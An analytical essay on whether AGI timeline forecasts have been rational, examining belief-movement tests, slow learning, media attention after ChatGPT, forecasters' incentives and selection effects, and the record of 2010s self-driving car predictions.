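| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

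The four sequences are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty. This equality holds for any kind of evidence. If p is her current belief and p′ is her next one, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2p − 1) × (p − p′). Since p′ must equal p on average, this difference averages zero.

Someone who changes her mind a lot without becoming more certain fails the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. AGI forecasters probably share this habit, since they get far less feedback.

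But the test is better at detecting swings than steady drift. It measures how strongly beliefs tend to return towards 50%. A forecast that climbs from 10% to 90% in small steps shows too much movement below 50% and too little above it, and the two cancel out. Critics of AGI forecasters allege drift towards one outcome, which Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting.

One person's forecast history is rarely enough to show that they updated irrationally. If total movement is measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, a proof shows that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% will exceed 1.64 less than 5% of the time. Lifland's changes from 10% to 20% and then to 50% add up to only 0.10. He would have had to jump between 10% and 50% more than ten times to exceed 1.64, although the true 5% threshold is probably lower.

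Too little movement in beliefs is even harder to establish from one case. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a tiny chance of making one each day. An observer who begins at 50% will become slightly more confident every day without a gaffe, until the politician wins. These updates are rational, and this steady rise happens half the time. A forecaster who thinks AI might stall in any given year is in a similar position.

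Applying the test to predicted dates wouldn't work either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however volatile, could be very likely for some rational person. A swing from 2060 to 2030 and back might be remarkable for someone who was sure AGI would arrive this century, but trivial for someone who thought it might take ten thousand years. Judging the swing would require knowing how uncertain the forecaster was at each point.

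*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AGI forecasters who did the same would revise their timelines too much in response to each month's product news, but take years to adjust fully to strong evidence such as the success of scaling. Their predicted dates would move earlier over a long period, with short reversals, roughly as Lifland's did.

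### Learning slowly without making a mistake

Rational forecasters can produce the same pattern if they do not know how the thing they are forecasting works. Economists had long known that professional forecasts of interest rates and economic growth err in the same direction year after year, and many concluded that the forecasters were irrational. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) objects that the standard tests of rationality wrongly assume forecasters know the true model of the economy.

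Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who revise their beliefs perfectly but have to learn the model from data. In 1951 these forecasters gave little weight to the possibility that interest rates could move far from their usual level and stay there. That was reasonable, since rates had been stable while the United States was on a gold or silver standard, as it had been for most of its history. Over the following decades, rates rose and fell enormously, and the simulated forecasters made the same systematic errors as the real ones for about 40 years. In another simulation, where the researchers knew the true model, forecasters who started with the wrong beliefs were still far from that model after 70 years of learning.

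Learning took so long because quarterly changes in rates contain little information about the long run. Several models can fit the short-term data equally well and still give different forecasts for rates in twenty years. Forecasters who start out expecting too little persistence underreact for decades, and those who expect too much overreact. Only someone who knows how things turned out can predict their errors. In a 2022 presentation of this work, Farmer and colleagues cited the economist Anna Cieslak's warning that such errors need not be "obvious" mistakes that people could have fixed at the time.

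AGI forecasters were in a similar position. In 2015, a forecaster who knew about the AI winters could reasonably expect an AI boom to fade. Each good year would make her only slightly more confident that this boom was different, so her timeline would shorten gradually for as long as the boom lasted. Her updates would still satisfy conservation of expected evidence, because she would have given real weight to a collapse that never came.

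Even people who took scaling seriously could be unsure what it implied for timelines. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. One person recalls that, over the next few years, some people argued that at this rate a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. They concluded that spending would then have to stop growing, and that another AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. The doubling time was probably six to ten months, and researchers later found that extra computation improved models more than the first scaling laws had implied. The early evidence for rapid scaling could therefore justify a longer timeline, which someone might then shorten as that evidence was corrected.

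This defence is weaker when people can learn quickly. Farmer and colleagues found that they do so when a pattern repeats often or when shocks fade fast. Benchmark scores for language models came out many times a year and kept beating forecasts, so forecasters had plenty of chances to learn. Slow learning is therefore a poor excuse for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose 2026 forecast fitted METR's old trend after METR had published a faster one. It is a better excuse for AGI dates, since even many benchmark results can't show directly how far AI is from AGI. Anyone using this defence could excuse almost any series of forecasts by choosing the starting belief afterwards, so they should be able to say what the forecaster believed at the start and why that was reasonable.

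### What a formal test would need

Augenblick and Rabin did not apply the movement test to AGI forecasts, nor did the people who charted those forecasts, and the existing records would not support it well. A proper test would need the same people to give their probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed year, using one definition, at regular intervals until that year has passed. It would have to include people who later lost interest, because those who stay may be the ones whose timelines shortened. Annual surveys of researchers do not follow individuals. The contributors to the Metaculus forecast change over time, and Kokotajlo's recorded forecasts switch between human-level intelligence, a "point of no return" and the automation of remote jobs.

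Adding more forecasters would not solve the problem, because they are all watching the same history. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. If each AGI forecaster contributed about as much movement as Lifland did between 2021 and 2024, reaching 3 would take around 30 people reacting to independent evidence, and a single question about AGI does not provide independent evidence.

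Researchers could test forecasts of smaller milestones, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and competition results, more easily than forecasts of AGI. Many questions about these milestones have closed, and a platform that stored every forecast would have their complete histories. If forecasters consistently raised their probabilities too slowly across many unrelated milestones, that would be good evidence that they also underreacted when forecasting AGI. The first complete histories for AGI will come from questions with short deadlines, such as the end of 2027.

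## Whether media attention reached expert forecasts

Records of AGI forecasts are too limited to formally test whether forecasters were rational, but we can get some indication of what they were reacting to from when their forecasts changed. Critics of the shorter timelines often blame media attention, which implies that experts would have given later AGI dates if the same AI systems had received less publicity.

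Whether media attention influenced expert forecasts is hard to test because a capable new model produces headlines and evidence at the same time. If forecasts shorten soon afterwards, the headlines may have influenced forecasters, or forecasters may have ignored the headlines and responded to the model itself. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only when publicity and evidence don't coincide, such as during a burst of coverage with little new research behind it, or after an important result that newspapers ignore.

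### How much coverage increased

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's summary calls the rise tenfold. Google searches also rose far above the previous year's level immediately after the release.

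The sample leaves out paywalled and specialist publications such as *The New York Times* and *Wired*, which AI researchers may be more likely to read. Google's results may also favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the increase. Ryazanov and colleagues did not measure what readers believed, and they make no causal claim.

Their review of earlier studies describes a previous surge that began between 2014 and 2016. In one of those studies, articles from 2018 contained about 40% of all mentions of AI since 1991. Researchers' AGI forecasts apparently did not shorten during that surge. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that included some people who had answered Grace's team in 2016. Among these repeat respondents, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant,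 so it is poor evidence that timelines lengthened. Coverage was also already rising in 2016 and could have influenced the first answers.

### The Metaculus revision of April 2022

Several people recorded the median forecast on Metaculus's weaker AGI question as it changed. The question is about a single system that can, among other things, pass a kind of Turing test, score well on a school exam and play a video game. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that the date had just moved six years earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called the fall the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) lists later medians. The Decoder reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020.

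| Date of reading | Median, weaker question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | Leong (comments) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Leong (comments) |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | New Savanna |
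| 24 March 2023 | Mid-2025 | Chris_Leong |

Between early April and 19 June 2022, the median moved from about 2042 to January 2029. ChatGPT came out more than five months later, and it could have moved the date by at most a little over a year in its first nine days. Mass coverage of ChatGPT therefore cannot explain most of the revision.

Research results are the obvious alternative explanation for the April fall. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander connected it with the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper on training models more efficiently. But he could think of four or five developments in the previous decade that had seemed just as exciting, and he found it weird that these three had halved the expected wait.

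Attention within a small community, outside the press, may also have contributed. Earlier that month Yudkowsky had published a despairing essay on LessWrong, a forum that many Metaculus forecasters read. Alexander thought the essay contained nothing new about timelines but had affected readers much more strongly because of its emotional framing. He worried about an information cascade in what he called an insular group.

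The April fall also attracted newcomers. A commenter on Leong's post noted that the number of people forecasting the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If all forecasts counted equally and all 70 newcomers gave early dates, the median would have moved to the 38th percentile of the original forecasts. Whether that date was six years earlier depends on how spread out those forecasts were. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so newcomers could have had a larger effect.

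Newcomers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because forecasters with good records also gave early dates that summer. Metaculus (2020) had asked people to predict when top forecasters, as of 1 July 2022, would expect the first AGI. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030, five years earlier than the community's median prediction.

The swings before 2022 look more like the effect of salience. The median fell by almost 20 years in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, then rose by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021. Fourteen months passing without AGI explains little of that rise. Research did not go badly in 2021 either. Gwern recalled in Chris_Leong's thread that many results that year supported scaling. One commenter wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. Fading excitement about GPT-3 would also fit the pattern, even without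 mass media coverage.

Metaculus forecasts shortened further in the months after ChatGPT's release. By late March 2023, the date for the weaker definition of AGI had moved up by more than two years, and the date for the stricter one had gone from 2040 in October 2022 to about 2033. Media coverage surged during those months, but OpenAI also released GPT-4, a much better model, ten days before the March reading. The stricter forecast also fluctuated widely, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, so part of its later fall may be noise.

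### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

Grace's team ran its 2022 survey from June to August, after the results that had apparently shifted Metaculus forecasts. The researchers who answered were well placed to understand PaLM and Chinchilla, but their forecast date for HLMI had barely changed since 2016. It fell to 2047 only in the October 2023 survey, from a 2022 figure that the team later recalculated as 2060.

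The best timing evidence that attention affected experts is that the researchers' forecast barely changed after important results with little mass coverage, but moved by 13 years once AI was front-page news. However, the models of 2023 were also better than those of spring 2022, and researchers could try them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists what happened between the surveys, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, rival chatbots, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, and governments' first steps towards regulation, but does not estimate how much each contributed. A survey in February 2023 would have helped separate the effects of attention and better models, because ChatGPT had by then received enormous publicity but GPT-4 was not yet available.

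The paper makes two other explanations for the jump less likely. Adding four more venues to the survey had no notable effect on opinion, so a changed sample probably did not produce the jump. Question wording did not produce it either. People give later dates when asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years than when asked for the year in which it reaches fixed probabilities, but in 2023 even the first wording gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 for both wordings combined in 2022.

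Researchers' expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%. The wait on the stricter Metaculus question fell from about 17 years to 10 between October 2022 and March 2023, or by roughly 40%. Metaculus forecasters followed AI closely and had already shortened their timelines in spring 2022, so their forecasts should have moved much less than the researchers' if the new models had told them little they didn't know. The similar declines suggest that the models did provide new information, but the evidence is weak because the Metaculus series is noisy and publicity could have influenced both groups.

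### What researchers did not change their minds about

Media coverage of AI grew more alarming after ChatGPT's release, so if researchers had absorbed the media's view, they should have become more worried about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people classify 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Many of the later sentences concerned fraud and other misuse, and others described vague threats from AI in general.

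Researchers do not seem to have taken their opinions about AI risk from the news. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. In both years, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. On a separate question, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about AI risk were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

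The next survey is harder to interpret. Portfolio reports that the median estimate of catastrophe doubled from 5% to 10% in December 2024, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median that far.

Other answers also suggest that general excitement did not spread through the field. Researchers' median estimates of how fast technology would advance after HLMI were the same in 2023 as in 2016. Of the 32 narrower milestones that Grace's team asked about in both 2022 and 2023, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later.

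However, the average date for those milestones moved only one year earlier. Most were no more than about ten years away, so they had less room to move, but the change was still proportionally smaller than the 13-year change for HLMI. Someone who had learned what language models could do should have found it easier to revise a forecast about a specific task than one about every task. The vaguer, more distant forecast moved more, as one would expect if an overall impression of AI influenced the answers.

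### Publicity and first-hand use

People who think the researchers reacted rationally reply that using ChatGPT was evidence rather than publicity. Companies choose what to demonstrate and journalists choose what to report, but users can ask questions from their own work and see the failures too.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is a major advance. If the model is a major advance, an enthusiastic article is 90% likely to appear; if not, the chance is 60%. Reading one such article should therefore raise her probability to 27%. Nine more articles about the same launch should add almost nothing, because journalists copy one another and quote the same people. If she treats all ten as independent evidence, she reaches 94%. Suppose instead she reads no articles and tests the model on a hard problem from her unpublished work. If a major advance has a 60% chance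 of solving it and an ordinary model has a 10% chance, one success should raise her probability to 60%.

A user who already knew earlier language models would have learned less from ChatGPT. Some insiders expected AGI soon without being prompted by publicity. New Savanna quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who reported in February 2020 that half of OpenAI's staff bet that AGI was likely within 15 years. Staff knew the models well, but people who already expected AGI were also more likely to join a company trying to build it.

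Wiblin gives a clearer example of someone changing his mind after using AI tools. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He was responding to evidence, because he had tested the tools on work he knew well. But that evidence was mostly about programming, and he could not tell from it how soon AI would overcome its weaknesses elsewhere.

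Specialist media may have influenced experts in the opposite direction shortly before. Wiblin recalls that doubts about AI agents, raised in a series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, dominated discussion inside the industry in autumn 2025, even though Epoch AI's composite index of benchmark scores was rising faster than before late 2024. The forecasters who lengthened their timelines that year had technical reasons, but the mood around them was also pessimistic. Wiblin thinks moods about AI have swung somewhat independently of the technology since 2021.

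Public statements by prominent scientists can be informative when the scientists have seen unpublished results or understand the technology better than their audience, but add little when they are reacting to a model everyone can use. Press coverage can also make a few opinions look like many. An earlier study described by Ryazanov and colleagues found that the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the media space given to such experts in the United States and Britain. Experts and political leaders became still more prominent in AI coverage after ChatGPT's release.

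An open letter helps indicate how many people share a concern, and a researcher may reasonably give some weight to the judgement of colleagues who signed it. But someone can sign a letter about safety without expecting AGI soon, so the letters of 2023 were weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive than about how many people were worried.

The effects of publicity and use partly overlap, because many people tried ChatGPT only after hearing about it. A researcher might have read the headlines, tested the model and then shortened her timeline because of what she found. Publicity helped cause that revision, but her reason for it was her own testing. She could still be criticised for not looking at language models earlier, or for reading too much into a few impressive answers. The charge of hype applies better to a colleague who read the same headlines and gave the same new date without testing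 the model.

An experiment could measure how common each response is. Before a major release, researchers would give their probability of AGI by a fixed year. The experimenter would then randomly assign them to read news coverage of the new model, read its technical results without commentary, test it on their own problems, or do none of these. If news coverage moved forecasts as much as testing did, publicity would be affecting forecasts in some way beyond drawing attention to evidence. The experimenter would need to ask again several months later, because a shift caused by excitement should fade sooner than one caused by evidence.

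## Motives for believing in short or long timelines

Forecasters may prefer one answer to another even if they never read the news. Critics of short timelines often point out that the people who give them sell AI, study its dangers or fund that work, and so gain if others expect AGI soon. They are accusing these people of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because it serves one's interests or wishes, usually without noticing. But predicting an early date also has disadvantages for the same people.

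### What each group stands to gain

Executives at AI companies have an obvious interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work, and ambitious researchers would rather join it than one with a distant goal. Employees who own shares benefit too. However, an executive who says AGI is two years away gives governments a reason to regulate her company now, and she will look foolish if it hasn't arrived by then. An employee who believes the same prediction may have to ask whether she should be helping to build something so dangerous, a question she can avoid by deciding that AGI is far off.

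Safety researchers' work seems more important if AGI is near, and donors give more readily to urgent causes. Yet researchers who predict early AGI can lose the respect of academic colleagues, and a research programme that needs twenty years is useless if AGI arrives in five. Early AGI is also frightening to anyone who expects it to be dangerous.

A foundation that has spent heavily on AI risk looks far-sighted if AGI is near, and its AI staff can argue for a bigger budget. But believing in short timelines could force it to drop long-term projects, spend money faster than it can check grants, and defend a strange-sounding belief to other donors. These pressures against short timelines could explain why Open Philanthropy's were long, if Yudkowsky is right that it reached them through invalid reasoning.

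Some people emphasise early AGI without thinking it the most likely outcome. A reader of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should focus on short timelines because their work has more effect if AGI comes early, when fewer people are prepared, the danger is greater, and the world has changed less and is easier to plan for. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 only a 20% chance could therefore reasonably spend most of her time on that possibility. Anyone inferring her forecast from her work would think she expected AGI much sooner than she does.

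### Taylor's accusation and Alexander's reply

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, argued that several pressures push discussion of AI towards short timelines. In her account, companies attract money by promising quick results. AGI projects tell a frightening story in which a rival will soon build AGI carelessly, so the responsible people must build it first and discuss their strategy in private. That secrecy keeps outsiders from checking their reasons. As evidence that these pressures had large effects, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, within ten years.

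Taylor also studied how researchers replied on Twitter to Gary Marcus's criticisms of deep learning. Some complained that he was only repeating what everyone in the field knew. She answered that if experts already knew deep learning couldn't reason, that was a reason to doubt short timelines, and the executives who believed in them had been fooled.

Scott Alexander objected in the comments to calling something a scam when the people involved honestly believed it. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of the people Taylor criticised were professors. He mainly objected that she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, her examples were about as likely to turn up whichever bias was stronger, which makes them weak evidence about which one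 was. He thought it would be more useful to survey AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

Taylor replied that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying. She compared herself to one side in a court case, which a judge still hears even though someone could argue the other side. That comparison works only if someone does argue the other side, and another commenter did. This commenter said that long timelines were the dominant and respectable view because researchers who remembered the AI winters feared losing funding if the excitement collapsed. The commenter linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away.

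Taylor also said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Her list of motives explains why other people might hold a belief she had already rejected, so it gives little help to an undecided reader. A commenter who returned to the discussion six years later admitted to having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical importance, and concluded that its promoters had been right about the direction of change "whatever their incentives".

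Alexander's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) argues, without mentioning AI, against relying on claims of bias to settle disagreements. People can name a bias behind almost any opinion, and they notice biases that work against their own side. It is also hard to tell whose bias matters. In a debate about teachers' pay, a teacher has more to gain than a plumber but probably knows more about teaching. An AI company's employees are in a similar position, since they own shares but have also seen unpublished results.

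Alexander thinks it is fair to bring up a bias when it is surprising, when someone can measure it, or when a less biased source is available. Nobody is surprised that AI executives profit from enthusiasm about AI, so a useful argument about their motives needs a measurement of the bias or a comparison with more neutral forecasters.

By 2026 people were suspicious of long timelines instead. One commenter on Alexander's Bio Anchors review suspected that social pressure had influenced both Cotra's dates and Carlsmith's early 5% estimate of catastrophe. Both forecasters had later revised their numbers in the direction that opinion around them was moving, although the commenter noted that they did so before ChatGPT. The commenter did not accuse either of deliberate deception, and admitted that the theory was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Alexander replied that anyone could say the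 same about any claim. Another reader had thought that people forecast AGI too early because they wanted to live to see it, but now believed the bias had run the other way. In both 2019 and 2026, people used motives to explain forecasts they already thought were wrong.

### Hoping to live to see AGI

The desire to live to see AGI is one of the few suspected motives that researchers have tested. Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* proposed a law, named after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the predictor's own lifetime. Maes had collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the predictors' seventieth birthdays. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept her data. Kelly wrote that he had not checked many other predictions.

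The AGI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected do not suggest that people choose timelines mainly because they want to live to see AGI. In a comment on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala checked 65 predictions, assuming that everyone lives to 80. Of these, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not. When he counted only each person's first prediction, the figures were 19 and 27. If wanting to see AGI were the main motive, far more of the dates should have fallen within the predictors' lifetimes.

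AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive just before their own death at 80, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 60-year-old about 20, so the correlation would be strongly negative. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

These tests count against a bias tied to a person's remaining years, but they would not detect a general hopefulness that made everyone's date five years too early. AI Impacts suggested also testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Grace's surveys contain a small hint of the opposite, since researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than others did and also gave a higher median chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power. Differences between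 regions can have many causes, but this one is not what we would expect from wishful thinking.

### Why people who work on AGI expect it sooner

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection by occupation. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. Grace (2015) calculated in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher.

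She offered three explanations. AGI researchers might be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are. They might be better informed than their colleagues. Or people who expected AGI soon might have been more likely to start working on it. She thought this last effect must account for some of the gap, but she could not tell how much each contributed because all three could produce similar distributions of dates. Optimism about one's own project cannot explain why the futurists, who were not building AGI, gave much the same date, but the futurist and miscellaneous groups combined had only 12 people.

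Selection can make the median forecast of people building AGI earlier than that of the whole field, even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect AGI in each of the years 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, so their median forecast is 2050. People who expect AGI sooner are more likely to work on it, so suppose that 18% of the 2030 group do, and 12%, 6%, 2% and 2% of the later groups. Of these 80 people, 36 expect AGI in 2030 and 24 in 2040, so their median is 2040. A survey of only the people building AGI would get a median ten years earlier than the field's, even though nobody had changed their forecast.

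If owning shares influences a researcher's forecast through motivated reasoning, her predicted date for AGI should move earlier when she receives them and later again after she leaves the company and sells them. Selection would produce no change at either point. Better information might change her date when she joins, but would give her no reason to change it back when she leaves. Grace's surveys cannot test this because they do not follow individuals over time.

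### Forecasters with less at stake

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates for human-level AI than experts in general do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted it between 2026 and 2029, with the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), whose members came from industry, academia and elsewhere. The current version of *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average panelist expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. In 2026, the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050.

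A gap of twenty years or more could reflect executives promoting their companies. It could also arise because people who doubt that anyone can build AGI soon rarely found companies to build it, and because the panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The comparison also does not separate industry from academia, since the panel includes both. Grace's team compared researchers in industry and academia on risk and found that both gave a median chance of at least 5% to extinction or a similar disaster, but that result does not show whether they also agree on dates.

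Superforecasters are a better check on career interests, since few of them depend on AI for a living. If such interests were making experts' dates too early, superforecasters should expect AGI later. In the 2022 tournament, they expected it 14 years later than the experts did. But in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected it by 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. The two exercises defined AGI differently, so this is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The superforecasters were also not more accurate, despite having less at stake. In 2022 they gave lower probabilities than the experts to the AI results that later occurred.

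Surveys of researchers have their own selection problem, because people with strong opinions about AI may be keener to answer. Most respondents do not seem to be enthusiasts, however. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. About 95% of respondents finished that survey, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Only 73% finished in 2022, which makes the earlier results somewhat less reliable.

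Grace's team also looked up details of many non-respondents. Women answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People with a first degree from Asia answered at 84% of the usual rate. Since they expected HLMI sooner, a fully representative sample would give a slightly earlier date. These checks cannot rule out differences of opinion unrelated to such traits. A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had declined because of their views, though Grace doubted that the share was so high.

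The survey organisers also have opinions and funders. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the latest round, has a title that ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the 2023 survey. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

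An influx of enthusiasts into the field is unlikely to explain why researchers' forecast dates moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Grace's team invited people who had published at leading venues in the previous year. Most of them must have chosen their field before ChatGPT came out, so newcomers could not have changed the sample much.

### Acting against one's interest

Many forecasters moved their AGI dates later in 2025, which suggests that commercial interest did not determine their forecasts. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew nearly fivefold that year, and the companies had more reason than ever to impress investors with early dates. Yet Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, moved his date later. Kokotajlo and Lifland did the same, although this undermined the title of AI 2027, the scenario that had made them well known.

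*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* complains that the forecasters behind AI 2027 postpone the date whenever they are wrong and insist they are still right. People can protect a favourite conclusion this way, but evidence does affect these forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland scored their own predictions, published what had changed their minds, and moved their dates earlier again when coding progressed faster than they expected.

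In 2026 some employees of AI companies asked for slower development, which would probably reduce the value of their own shares. Sceptics reply that when a company warns that its product may be too powerful to release safely, it also advertises that power to customers and investors, and that a company may welcome rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Nonprofits and universities can benefit similarly, as one of Taylor's readers pointed out, because a technology with great promise and great dangers creates demand for expert advice.

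This is a good reason to be unimpressed by warnings that do the speaker no harm. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a request that would hold back the speaker's own company, and it cannot explain why Amodei moved his date later, since that makes his products sound less powerful. If a sceptic treats early dates, late dates, boasts and warnings all as advertising, nothing an employee says can be evidence for that theory, because it fits any statement. The requests are also weak evidence about dates, because an employee who gives AGI within five years only a 10% chance could still want her company to slow down.

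### How much to discount a forecast

Motives matter when someone asks to be trusted, for instance on the basis of results that a company has not published. They are irrelevant when readers can check the evidence for themselves, as with a formal proof by an AI system, which is equally valid whoever profits from it.

Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, and then an executive announces that it will arrive by then. She thinks there is an 80% chance he would say this if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, because the announcement helps his company either way. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which raises her forecast to 36%. If the probabilities were 60% and 20% for an equally well-informed person with nothing to gain, the ratio would be 3, and the same statement from that person would raise her forecast to 56%. The executive's interest makes his statement much less informative,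 but it gives her no reason to lower her forecast.

When people who work on AGI give a date without reasons, the old comparison between groups suggests a rough correction. Measured from 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala published their analysis, the median predicted date was 21 years away for AGI researchers and 39 for other AI researchers. Nobody knows how much of that difference came from better information. If about half did, a reader should lengthen an AGI researcher's expected wait by a little over 40%, from ten years to about fourteen, for example. The reader should not also discount the researcher's arguments, and should be equally wary of late dates from people who have built careers on rival methods.

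People can easily discount a forecast too much because of who holds it. Lifland's median was 2060 when he was discounting short timelines for this reason, and he has since moved it more than two decades earlier.

Changes in a group's forecasts need less correction for bias than the dates themselves, because a constant bias affects the old and new dates equally. But executives' incentives to promote their companies grew as investment in AI increased, so a reader can reasonably ignore any of their revisions that come without evidence. The volunteers on Metaculus, who had no company to promote, also shortened their timelines.

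## What the self-driving car predictions of the 2010s show

In the 2010s, leaders of self-driving car companies also predicted early dates for their technology while they had money at stake. Most of those dates have passed, and people who doubt short AGI timelines often cite those predictions. Driverless taxis now exist, unlike AGI, so the sceptics' predictions can be checked as well as the optimists'.

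In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted a journalist's list that included promises by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and a hope expressed by Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until about the time it became Waymo. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls a plan that Waymo and the carmaker Fiat Chrysler announced in 2018.

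| Who | Promise or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Urmson, before 2019 | Driverless cars so common by 2020 that his son would need no licence | In 2019 Waymo's Phoenix trial was open to 400 approved people |
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas with complete autonomy by 2017 | Tesla's public rides with no human supervisor on board began in 2026 |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Not done by May 2019 |
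| Musk, 2017 | People can sleep in their moving Teslas in about two years | Still dangerous in 2019 |
| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, 2018 | Up to 62,000 minivans for driverless service | Waymo had about 1,800 cars in August 2025 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas in 2020 that need nobody's attention | No driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020 |

These examples are typical. In 2017, Brooks compiled a chart of 20 predictions by executives, which he reviews in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025, and by his judgement none had come true, even late. He counts a car as self-driving only if it never needs human help, so a more lenient judge might have counted a few as having come true late.

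### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo served five American cities at the start of 2026. By 3 November it served 15, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, as UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports.

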